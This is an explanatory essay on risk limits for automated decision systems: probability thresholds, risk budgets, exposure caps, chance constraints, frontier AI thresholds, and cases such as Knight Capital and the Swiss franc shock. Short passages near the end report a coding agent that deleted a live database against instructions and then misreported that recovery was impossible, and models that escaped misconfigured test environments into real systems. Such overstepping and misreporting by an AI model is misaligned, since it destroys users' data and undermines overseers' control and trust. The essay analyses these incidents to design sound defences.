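
ONR's levels for radiation doses form a staircase in which a dose ten times larger has to be ten times rarer. Dutch planning policy for sites with dangerous substances has long used a smooth and much steeper curve. Let F(N) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The guide value is

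F(N) ≤ 10⁻³/N², for N of 10 or more.

The guide value allows an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, one with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years, and one with at least 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. The figure for 100 deaths equals ONR's lower level. Local authorities may exceed the guide value if they justify the decision.

Because the curve's frequency limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, a site can fail even though it kills fewer people on average than a site that passes. Suppose site P has an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, and site Q has one that kills 100 people twice in 10 million years. P averages 0.0001 deaths a year and just passes. Q averages 0.00002, a fifth as many, but fails because the curve allows an accident that size only once in 10 million years.

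Critics see this as a way of letting more people die. The usual defence is that 100 deaths in one place do more damage than 100 separate deaths, because they can overwhelm hospitals and break up a community. If N² correctly describes that extra damage, Q is worse. But the exponent is a policy choice, and with N in place of N², ten accidents with 10 deaths each would count the same as one accident with 100. A designer who adopts the N² curve should be able to explain why a loss twice as large must be four times as rare.

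### One bad year in 200

Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, has a far looser limit. An insurer must hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with a probability of at least 99.5%, so losses may exceed the required capital in at most one year in 200. This required amount is the one-year Value at Risk at 99.5%.

An insurer that stayed exactly at this limit for 40 years would have an 18% chance of at least one such year. Among 100 independent insurers at the limit, there would be a 39% chance of at least one failure each year. Regulators can accept this because other firms can take over a failed insurer's policies. The insurer's owners may be less willing to accept it. If a market crash hits all 100 insurers together, there may also be no firm left to take over the policies.

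Few regulators calculated their limits from costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied them from other industries or countries, while some looked at the risks that people already accept, for example when driving. The limits vary widely. In a survey they cite, British regulators accept an accident with 1,000 deaths once in a million years in the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss regulators accept one once in 100 billion years for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. Designers of an automated decision system who copy one of these numbers would also have to decide whether it applies to an hour, a year, a site or a whole industry.

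### Dividing a risk budget

Suppose an engine makes ten million decisions a year, about one every three seconds, and its owners accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year. That total is the risk budget. The engine needs a limit for each decision, and the usual way to get one relies on Boole's inequality. If decision i causes a catastrophe with probability pᵢ, then

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

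The engine stays within its budget if the individual probabilities add up to no more than 0.001. Dividing that budget equally allows each decision a probability of 0.001/10,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The inequality is only slightly conservative here, because if the decisions are independent, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^10,000,000, or 0.0009995.

Equal shares are simple, but they can exclude good options without improving safety. US regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. As Koessler and colleagues describe, the regulators then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with risks of 60, 10 and 10 in a million passes the new rule but fails the old one because of the 60, even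 though its total of 80 is below the 90 that the old rule allowed. An engine can similarly give a larger share of its risk budget to the decisions where a little more risk brings the most benefit, as long as the shares add up to the same total.

### When all the decisions fail together

Boole's inequality holds even if the decisions are not independent, provided that each pᵢ covers every way in which decision i can fail. But engineers usually estimate the risk of an order on the assumption that the software and the price data are sound, so all ten million estimates omit the risk that either is faulty.

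Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that a faulty update makes the engine place ruinous orders. Each decision seems to meet its limit of one in ten billion, and these risks add up to the budget of 0.001. But that sum omits the update, and the true chance of catastrophe is about 0.003, three times the budget. Making individual decisions safer hardly helps, because even if all their other risks fell to zero, the risk from the update would still be twice the budget.

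Adding the shared fault to each pᵢ creates the opposite problem. Suppose the chance of a faulty update is 1 in 2,000, the fault lasts all year and nothing else can go wrong. The engine uses half its budget. But each decision has a 0.0005 probability of failing, five million times its share, and the sum is 5,000, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The rule would exclude every decision, even though the engine complies with the yearly limit.

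A limit per decision also can't show how many catastrophes happen at once. Compare two engines whose decisions each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ of causing one:

- In the first, failures are independent. There is about a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a catastrophe, and it will almost certainly be a single one.
- In the second, a single fault with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ a year makes all ten million decisions fail.

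Both engines average 0.001 catastrophes a year. For a firm that goes bankrupt at the first catastrophe, the second engine is ten million times safer. But if each failed decision kills a patient, the second engine could kill as many people as live in a large city. A frequency-severity curve like the Dutch one would distinguish the two engines.

It therefore makes sense to set aside part of the budget for shared faults before dividing the rest among decisions. The owners might reserve 0.0005 a year for these faults and count each one once, whether it lies in the price feed, the software or the limit check. The other 0.0005 leaves 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for each decision. The reserved half is more difficult because it covers the faults that the engine's own model is least likely to contain. Nuclear engineers use several independent barriers so that one fault doesn't defeat them all. An engine's equivalent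 would be a limit check that runs on separate software with its own price data.

Dividing by time has a similar weakness. Suppose a plant's risk of killing a given person is 1 in 1,000 per year for one month and 1 in a million per year for the other eleven. The total for the year is about 0.000084, just under ONR's upper level of 0.0001, although for one month the risk was ten times that level. Under the 2026 draft, inspectors should not accept averaging over a longer period as the sole justification, and should be wary of operators who keep extending a "temporary" period of high risk.

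### Two acts that pass and a pair that fails

Dividing the budget requires deciding what counts as one act. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that this decision matters a great deal. They criticized moral absolutism, the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they do. They asked what an absolutist should do when unsure whether the person is innocent.

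In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. If he is doing it on purpose, shooting him is a permissible defence of the ten, but he may be innocent. If the absolutist forbids shooting whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, the prohibition will apply in almost every case, because nobody is ever certain. So suppose the absolutist permits the shot when the probability of innocence is 5% or less.

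Suppose a second skier, in another valley, threatens ten other people. Each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent, so shooting either one passes the threshold. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so shooting both fails it. The absolutist has to say that it is right to shoot the first and right to shoot the second, but wrong to shoot both.

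An engine with a limit on each decision has the same problem. If the limit on the chance of ruining the firm is 0.001, an order with a chance of about 0.0012 fails. But a trader can split it into two orders that each have a chance of 0.0006, and both pass.

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the absolutist by arguing that the prohibition protects each individual separately. Each skier can demand that the shooter be sure enough about him, but there is no further person who could complain about the pair. The absolutist can then permit both shots and ignore the combined probability. This is a good answer if the rule is about people's rights, but it doesn't work for the firm, because both orders put the same capital at risk and the owners care only whether it survives.

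Another reply is to apply the threshold to everything the agent does over some period. The first shot then uses up 4 of the 5 percentage points, and the second is forbidden. This removes the contradiction, but the ten people in the second valley die because of what happened in the first. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer argues more broadly that rules giving one consideration absolute priority risk becoming irrelevant in practice, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical in the way Jackson and Smith describe.

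This second reply seems hard to accept in the skiers' case, but it is much more reasonable for an engine, since a firm that has already taken a large risk with its capital this week has less room for another. The choice of period is still arbitrary. An engine that starts a new budget every Monday could take a large risk on Sunday night and another a few hours later. A rolling total over the past seven days would prevent this, but the engine could still take a second large risk as soon as the first was more than seven days old.

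Designers could instead replace the threshold with a large but finite penalty for each expected death of an innocent person. Expected penalties add up, so if two acts are each justified despite their penalties, doing both is also justified, unless they interfere with each other. This is the penalty from the example of the firm, and designers would again have to choose its weight. If they want a hard limit, they have to accept that it will depend on how they group decisions, and choose the group according to what would be lost. If all the decisions draw on one firm's capital, the limit should apply to the firm as a whole.

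### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

Developers of frontier AI models make few release decisions, but each can affect millions of people. Koessler and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ask whether these companies should have limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. It might allow a model to raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by no more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, at which the company has to add safeguards.

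A company can test a capability in-house, but the risk also depends on how many people want to use it in an attack, what else they would need, and how well others are prepared.

The argument for risk thresholds is that they limit risk itself, which is what people care about. A company that limits capabilities instead might spend heavily on preventing one that turns out to be harmless. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let the company compare biological with cyber risks and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. And a threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for the company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

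Koessler and colleagues concede that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There is little data from past incidents, researchers understand the models poorly, and the information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. ONR doesn't use numerical risk levels for nuclear security because intelligent adversaries plan deliberately, which makes their behaviour hard to estimate numerically. Much of the danger from AI models also comes from deliberate misuse.

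Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions on the capability thresholds. The company first chooses a risk threshold, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and then finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold without further safeguards.

Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 increase in the yearly chance of a mass attack. Ten groups a year attempt one, and a model with a certain capability raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 20,000. The total increase is about 1 in 2,000, five times the threshold, so this capability needs safeguards. If the safeguards block nine in ten attempts to use the model, the increase falls to about 1 in 20,000 and the company can release it. But if there are 100 groups instead of ten, the increase is about 1 in 2,000 again,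 even with the safeguards. Since nobody knows the number of groups that precisely, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

Their advice leaves room for judgement, and a company under commercial pressure may use that room. But it also gives the company a reason for its capability threshold, and outsiders can examine that reason.

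### What companies and the EU do

In practice, the link between the two thresholds is often weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, finds that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. Some companies connect these to general scenarios of harm, but this tends to establish that the harm is possible without showing much about how likely it is. Without a probability, it is hard to determine how strong the safeguards have to be.

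Companies also use their thresholds differently. In the 2025 policies that Ziosi and colleagues cite, crossing Meta's thresholds leads to outcomes such as stopping development or withholding a model, while crossing Anthropic's or OpenAI's triggers successive levels of safeguards. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

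Companies can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that follow the code must state their acceptance criteria in advance. They define risk tiers by what the model can do, may add estimates of the risk itself, and must include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around.

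Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on a test of laboratory skills. Later improvements might add 10 points, and the test might understate the model's ability by another 5, so the company should act at 65%. Ziosi and colleagues report that company policies often have no such margin. Without one, this company would wait until the model scored 80%, when it might already have been dangerous for months.

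Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model, a competitor's model or a world without AI. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, since it would be odd to attribute cyberattacks to a model if they would have happened anyway. But they add that someone has to define the baseline clearly.

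A moving baseline recreates Jackson and Smith's problem. If each model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a disaster, compared with the model before it, then ten successive models that each add half that amount will all pass, and together they will add 5 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this gradual rise, and competition makes it worse when companies measure themselves against each other's latest models. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of the ten models existed, would allow only the first two, which together would use up the whole allowance.

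Ziosi and colleagues find that companies usually accept or reject each risk separately, with no stated method for adding them up. Five risks of 1 in 10,000 could give a total of 5 in 10,000. But there is no agreed unit for adding some harms, such as discrimination or a loss of trust, to deaths. Under one established method in other industries, an operator may take on a new risk if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. That may be sensible for ordinary accidents, but a company shouldn't be able to offset a higher chance of an irreversible catastrophe by having fewer minor accidents.

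### The reward for a low estimate

A numerical limit gives whoever estimates the risk a reason to find a low number. If a company may release a model at an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 but not at 3 in 10,000, it will look harder for mistakes in the higher estimate than in the lower one. It can reach the lower number without lying, because different defensible assumptions about attackers or safeguards can change the estimate by more than a factor of three. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and add that the calculation can make the desired result look more rigorous than it is.

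They respond by changing who makes the estimates. Regulators can check the companies' figures or produce their own. They can also require companies to add assessors from different backgrounds and from outside the company. Another safeguard is to divide the risk into stages so that no assessor estimates the final number. For a biological attack, different people could judge how much a model helps with conceiving the attack, acquiring the material, and magnifying, formulating and releasing the weapon.

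Using a separate assessor for each stage works well against a single biased assessor. If the overall probability is the product of five stages and one assessor gives half the true value, the result is also halved. If all five assessors halve their estimates, for example because they all want to keep the company as a client, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times too low. A true risk of 16 in 10,000 would then appear as 0.5 in 10,000 and pass. Separating the assessors therefore helps only if they are also independent of the company. Ziosi and colleagues note that in many supposedly external assessments, the developer chooses and pays the assessor and may be able to veto publication of bad results.

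Capability thresholds reduce the problem but don't remove it. A company that wants to stay below a threshold can test its model with weak prompts, too little time or the wrong tools. If the company gives access to the model, an outside tester can repeat the test with more effort, which makes the result easier to check than an estimate that depends on the intentions of unknown attackers. The problem also arises when no limit is stated, because a company that wants to release a model can then call the risk low without giving a number, and outsiders have nothing to check.

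## Caps on exposure that need no probabilities

An exposure cap is a fixed limit on how much a system can lose. The system rules out every option that could exceed the limit, even if the chance of that is one in a trillion. Applying the cap doesn't require a probability, so companies have no incentive to estimate a low one. A company can still understate the worst possible loss, but outsiders can usually check the size of a loss more easily than its probability.

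Let L(x) be the worst loss that option x could cause, C the worst loss still possible from everything the system has already committed to, and K the cap. The feasible set is then

F = all options x for which C + L(x) ≤ K.

Probabilities still affect the score E[R(x)] that the engine maximises over F, but they have no influence on which options are in F.

### Applying a cap step by step

For each decision, the engine goes through five steps:

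1. It computes the worst-case loss of each option.
2. It adds the worst-case loss from existing commitments, including orders that it has sent but nobody has filled yet.
3. It compares the total with the cap.
4. It blocks the options that exceed the cap and takes the best-scoring option that passes.
5. If nothing passes, it takes the fallback action.

Suppose the firm with capital of 20,000 caps its worst-case loss at 15,000, so that it would always have at least 5,000 left. Its open positions could lose up to 9,000.

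| Option | Average gain | Worst loss | Worst total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 8,000 | 17,000 | blocked |
| E | 7 | 5,000 | 14,000 | passes, chosen |
| B | 4 | 100 | 9,100 | passes |

After the engine takes E, its commitments total 14,000, so it cannot take E again. It can take B ten times, which brings the total to exactly 15,000. No option passes after that, and the fallback might be to place no new orders until some positions close.

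Adding up worst cases is safe because two positions together can never lose more than the sum of their separate worst losses, though they may lose less. If one position loses 5,000 only when a price rises and another loses 5,000 only when the same price falls, the pair can't lose 10,000. An engine that offsets the two positions can fit more under the cap, but it then relies on a model of how they move together.

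The engine also has to reserve the amount before it sends an order. Suppose two parts of the program propose E at the same instant, when commitments are 9,000. Each part calculates a total of 14,000 and lets its order through, so the firm has 19,000 at risk.

### Borrowers, orders, tanks and agents

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, an international standard for bank regulation, limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses first. The limit is 15% between globally important banks. Neither limit depends on how likely the counterparty is to default. The committee's main capital rules do weight loans by risk, but they assume that a bank spreads its lending over infinitely many small borrowers, so they leave out the damage from one huge borrower failing.

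The standard counts connected borrowers as one. Two companies are connected if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital has lent $15 billion to a carmaker and $6 billion to a supplier that earns most of its income from that carmaker. If the bank lent the carmaker another $5 billion, the carmaker alone would owe $20 billion, which is within the $25 billion limit, but the pair would owe $26 billion. The bank can therefore lend the carmaker at most $4 billion more.

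This cap isn't a strict worst-case limit. A credit line that a client hasn't used can count for as little as 10% of its size, although a client in trouble may draw all of it before failing. The standard exempts lending to governments. Four unconnected borrowers could also each reach the 25% cap, and if all four failed and repaid nothing, the bank would lose all its Tier 1 capital.

Stockbrokers need a faster cap, because software can place thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires brokers to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for their own trading, and to reject orders that would exceed them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires this check to be automatic and to happen before the order reaches an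 exchange. One commenter on the draft rule wanted brokers to count only executed orders and block further ones once those exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because losses can build up too quickly.

The rule also requires a check for mistaken orders. The SEC's example is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so an exposure cap treats them alike. Detecting the mistake requires comparing the order's price with the market price.

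The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to keep the financial controls under their direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen its own limit. SEC staff leave the amount of the limit to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

Chemical plants can cap the quantity of a dangerous substance on site. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up the principle in 1978 as "what you don't have, can't leak". In 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant made the substance only as an intermediate. A plant that consumes such a chemical as fast as it makes it needs to hold only a few kilograms, so no more than that can escape even if every valve and alarm fails. In Britain, companies need official consent to keep more than a listed quantity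 of certain substances, and the consent states the maximum they may hold.

For an AI agent, the equivalents are a spending limit and a restricted set of permissions. An agent with a prepaid card holding 500 can't spend more than that. An agent whose password only lets it read a database can't delete the records with that password. If the agent has a company credit card and an instruction to spend no more than 500, the limit is much weaker, because it depends on the model following the instruction.

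### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning, about a year after Rule 15c3-5 began to apply to it. The broker accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. A counter had once stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

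In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician forgot to copy it to the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it did not detect that the customers' orders were already complete.

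The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy later.

Knight had several limits, but none of them stopped the orders:

| Limit or control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades | Nothing connected the account to the router |
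| Cap on order prices, 9.5% from the market price | It did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and would have missed smaller price moves anyway |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders that Knight had sent but nobody had filled |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades after they happened, gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |

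Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened but could not quickly tell where the trades came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages.

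If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for any employee watching a screen to react. If the account's $2 million limit had blocked further orders, and Knight had lost the same share of its position, about 7%, its loss would have been around $140,000. A firm-wide cap would have helped less, because it would have had to leave room for a business that handled a tenth of the market. Knight could set a much tighter limit on an account that should have held very little.

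Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Stop-losses and the Swiss franc

Knight's $2 million limit could work only if somebody acted on it in time. Designers can test whether a limit is a true cap by supposing that all people and software stop working right after the action, and asking how much the firm could still lose. A position limit that depends on an employee to monitor it fails this test, unlike a prepaid card.

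A stop-loss order, which many traders rely on to limit their losses, also fails as a cap. It instructs a broker to close a position when the price reaches a chosen level, but the broker can close it near that level only if somebody is willing to trade there.

From September 2011 the Swiss National Bank held the euro at or above 1.20 francs. On 15 January 2015 it gave up the policy without warning, two days after calling it a cornerstone, and the euro collapsed. Clients of IG, a British spread-betting firm, had stop-losses in place, but IG closed their positions at about 0.925. A guaranteed stop, where the firm promises the price, was not available for this pair of currencies, according to Lynch, in *How could a teacher on £18,000pa lose £280,000 spread betting?*

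Suppose a client had bought €100,000 at 1.20 francs per euro with a stop at 1.18, expecting to lose at most 2,000 francs. At 0.925, the loss was 27,500 francs, almost 14 times as much.

IG and its clients disagreed about the cause. IG said that banks had withdrawn their prices and nobody was buying. Clients blamed a delay of about ten minutes before IG sold their positions in a single €115 million order. Euromoney's *Spread-betting poster-child IG in the line of fire post-SNB* reports that IG also manually processed stop orders above an undisclosed threshold. Under either explanation, the client's limit depended on other people acting quickly in a panic.

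Even a completed sale could be repriced. Saxo Bank closed one client's position near the stop price of 1.1960 and later lowered the price. His loss was around £70,000, according to Finance Magnates' *Saxo Bank CHF Handling Cleared by Third Danish Authority*. In 2019 the Danish Supreme Court ruled that Saxo had done nothing wrong by executing trades below the stop-loss rates (Kimberley, 2019, *Saxo Bank Wins Swiss Franc Case*).

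A client who wanted a true cap of 2,000 francs would have had to buy fewer euros. To allow for the euro falling to zero, the client could have bought at most €1,667 at 1.20, a sixtieth of the original position. A client who assumed that the euro could at most halve could have bought €3,333. That assumption would have been slightly too optimistic, because the lowest quote that day was 0.5696, at which the client would have lost about 2,100 francs.

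A guarantee can cap a client's loss, but the guarantor bears the rest. The US broker FXCM had promised to reset negative client balances to zero. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, alleged in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016) that this promise was illegal and that FXCM fell at least $200 million short of its capital requirement of about $25 million. Brokers that made no such promise could also lose money, because many clients couldn't pay what they owed. According to Fortune's *Swiss bombshell leaves blood on floor from New York to New Zealand* (2015), Excel Markets in New Zealand had to close after its clients lost far more than they had in their accounts.

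### Losses the cap does not count

A cap limits only the losses its designers included. Excel's clients had deposits, but the firm was still exposed to any losses they could not pay. A cap on the firm's own trading would have indicated little danger because it excluded this exposure.

A cap on the size of positions also fails to cap losses for a firm that sells short. A firm that buys shares for $2 million can lose at most that amount, but if it sells $2 million of shares short, its possible loss is unlimited because the price can rise without limit. To cap its losses, the firm has to ban short sales or buy a contract that fixes the highest price it might pay, in which case it depends on the seller to honour the contract.

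Some firms also deliberately exclude certain types of order from their checks for mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, lists firms that have done this. Such exclusions may be convenient in normal trading, but a faulty program can send orders of the excluded types too.

### Many copies under one cap

Five copies of an engine with a cap of $1 million each can lose $5 million together. The SEC addresses this problem for a broker that gives a customer access to five exchanges. If the customer's total limit is $1 million, the broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but it may not raise the limit at one exchange to make up for unused room at another. The total then holds even if the five checks share no data. But the customer can't place a $300,000 order on one exchange, even when it has no orders elsewhere.

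The alternative is a shared ledger from which every copy reserves part of the total. A busy copy can then use what the others don't need, but each copy has to wait for the ledger to respond, and a fault in the ledger affects them all. If the ledger doesn't respond, the copies should treat the cap as used up. FINRA still finds brokers that rely on several separate control systems without considering them together.

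Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent, each with a daily limit of 500. The company could lose 500,000 in a day. The copies would be unlikely to fail together if they were independent, but one misleading web page may cause all copies of the same model to fail.

Something similar happened in the currency market in January 2015. *Judgement Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that algorithmic trading made the market work worse after the Swiss announcement. *Algos all go?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that the algorithms had responded in similar ways. Each trader might have been able to leave the market safely if no others were leaving, but when many programs withdraw or sell at once, each one's worst loss is larger than a calculation for a single trader would show.

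### Boundaries that nobody checked

Permission limits work only if they actually restrict what the system can do. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

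Lemkin's ban was only an instruction, so the agent still had the access it needed to delete the records. Replit responded by announcing that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones. If the agent also has no password for the live database, it can destroy only the development copy, even when it ignores its instructions. Designers can test this by using the agent's password to try to delete a dummy record in the live database.

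The same problem can affect safety tests. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. A test environment contains any damage only if the model has no route out of it, and telling the model that it is in a simulation doesn't block a route. Testers therefore need to check the network connections before they start.

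### What a cap costs

A cap excludes good options along with bad ones. In the firm's table, the cap rules out option D, which would earn 12 on average, and the firm takes option E, which earns 7, so the cap costs 5 on that decision. Designers can calculate this cost by running the optimiser with and without the cap. They can also test looser caps. Raising the cap to 16,000 would gain nothing, but raising it to 17,000 would recover the whole 5.

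A strict cap is most restrictive when the worst case is far from the usual one. The currency client would have had to give up over 98% of the position to guard against a euro worth nothing. A strict cap also restricts trading firms that send many orders and expect the market to fill only a few. If a firm has 100 open orders of $10,000 each and the market usually fills two, the cap has to count the full $1 million, although the firm's usual exposure is $20,000.

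Several commenters on the SEC's rule asked for more flexibility, and the SEC allows brokers to discount unfilled orders according to how likely they are to be filled, if the brokers keep checking their models. This recovers much of the lost business but makes the cap depend on a probability again. The discount is most likely to be wrong when prices move suddenly and the market fills all the orders at once, in this case for 50 times the usual amount.

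People are tempted to raise a cap because it constrains operations every day but prevents a catastrophe only rarely. FINRA has found that some firms have inadequate procedures for approving temporary increases and for restoring the old limits afterward. Its list of effective practices includes having a process for restoring the original limits and reviewing any automated controls that do this.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

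Stopping is a safe fallback only if the system's existing commitments are safe. FXCM had "seatbelts" that halted trading or suppressed prices during extreme movements. The CFTC alleges the seatbelts triggered within seconds of the Swiss announcement, when the euro fell to 1.1659 francs, and prevented clients from closing their positions. By the time FXCM reset them almost 45 minutes later, the euro had fallen as low as 1.0120 francs. The CFTC says the seatbelts were designed for faulty prices and did not account for a real crash.

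A simple improvement is to let through any action that reduces the worst-case total, even when the total is already above the cap. A firm that has exceeded its limit can still sell what it owns or buy back what it has sold short. The engine has to recalculate the whole total for each order, because a rule that counts every order as additional exposure would also block orders that reduce it.

Some cases are harder because an action that might prevent a loss also increases the largest possible loss. Suppose the bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital has lent $24 billion to a company that will fail without another $3 billion. If the bank refuses, it could lose $24 billion. If it lends, the company has an even chance of surviving, but the bank could lose $27 billion. Assuming a failed company repays nothing, the bank would lose $13.5 billion on average by lending and $24 billion by refusing,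 but the $25 billion cap still forbids the loan.

Blocking a rescue loan that would breach the limit may be right, because bankers who have already lent too much tend to be optimistic about a rescue. The Basel standard treats breaches as rare exceptions that banks must report immediately and correct quickly. To keep the option of a rescue loan within the rules, a bank would have to stop lending well below the limit.

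In some systems, no fallback is free of catastrophic risk. A person with type 1 diabetes can die from too much insulin or from too little, so an automated pump cannot make itself safe by switching off. A maximum dose per hour reduces the risk of an overdose but does not prevent an underdose. A cap that excluded every action that could end in death would leave the pump with no permitted action, so its designers have to compare how likely each action is to kill the patient.

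## Limits on the probability of catastrophe

The designers of an insulin pump can limit how likely each dose is to kill the patient. Such a limit is a chance constraint. Let L(x) now stand for the uncertain loss from option x, with gains counted as negative losses. Let ℓ be the loss limit and ε the highest acceptable violation probability. The feasible set is then

F = all options x for which P(L(x) > ℓ) ≤ ε.

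For the firm, ℓ is its capital of 20,000. Option A passes only if ε is at least 1 in 10,000.

Some industries use very small values of ε. *Optimization Under Rare Events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) gives the example of European electricity reserves, which should fall short at most once in 20 years. Operators usually buy these reserves by the hour, and 20 years is about 175,000 hours, so ε is about 1 in 175,000 per hour.

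A joint chance constraint covers several requirements at once. The pump, for example, has to keep blood sugar below one level and above another. Its designers can measure how far blood sugar goes past each limit, take the larger figure, and require it to be at or below zero with probability 1 − ε.

### Value at Risk

Value at Risk expresses the same limit as an amount of money. At a level of 1 − ε,

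VaR = the smallest number z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1 − ε.

Requiring a VaR of at most ℓ is equivalent to the chance constraint, as *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* shows for an investment portfolio.

Option A gains 10 in 99.99% of decisions, so its 99.9% VaR is −10, a gain of 10. It therefore meets a 99.9% VaR limit even if the firm sets the limit at zero. The size of the rare loss doesn't affect this figure. The VaR is the same at the 99.99% level, but at 99.995% it is a loss of 50,000. An optimiser under a VaR limit can therefore raise its score by moving losses into the part of the tail that VaR leaves out.

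### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional Value at Risk is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. For option A, the worst 0.1% of decisions consists of all the large losses, which make up a tenth of it, and ordinary decisions that gain 10. The 99.9% CVaR is therefore

0.1 × 50,000 − 0.9 × 10 = 4,991.

Option B never loses more than 100, so its CVaR cannot exceed 100. A CVaR limit of 1,000 excludes A and keeps B.

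Many papers define CVaR more briefly, as the average loss given that the loss is at least the VaR. *Efficient Optimization Procedures for CVaR-Constrained Optimization with Regularly Varying Risk Factors* (Senapati, Blanchet and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for losses with a density, which spread smoothly over a range. But Option A has only two outcomes. Its VaR is −10 and both outcomes are at least −10, so a program using the short definition would average all the decisions, get a gain of 4.999 and accept A.

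R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids this problem:

CVaR = the minimum, over all numbers z, of z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/ε.

Kurbucz (2026) notes in *Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* that they later extended it to general loss distributions. It therefore also works for A. The table covers four values of z with ε = 0.001.

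| z | E[max(L − z, 0)]/ε | Total |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 15,001 | 14,981 |
| −10 | 5,001 | 4,991 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,900 | 5,900 |

The minimum is the CVaR, and the z that achieves it is the VaR. If several values of z achieve the minimum, the VaR is the smallest of them. The formula is useful in optimisation because the optimiser can treat z as one more variable and search for it together with the best option, without finding the VaR first.

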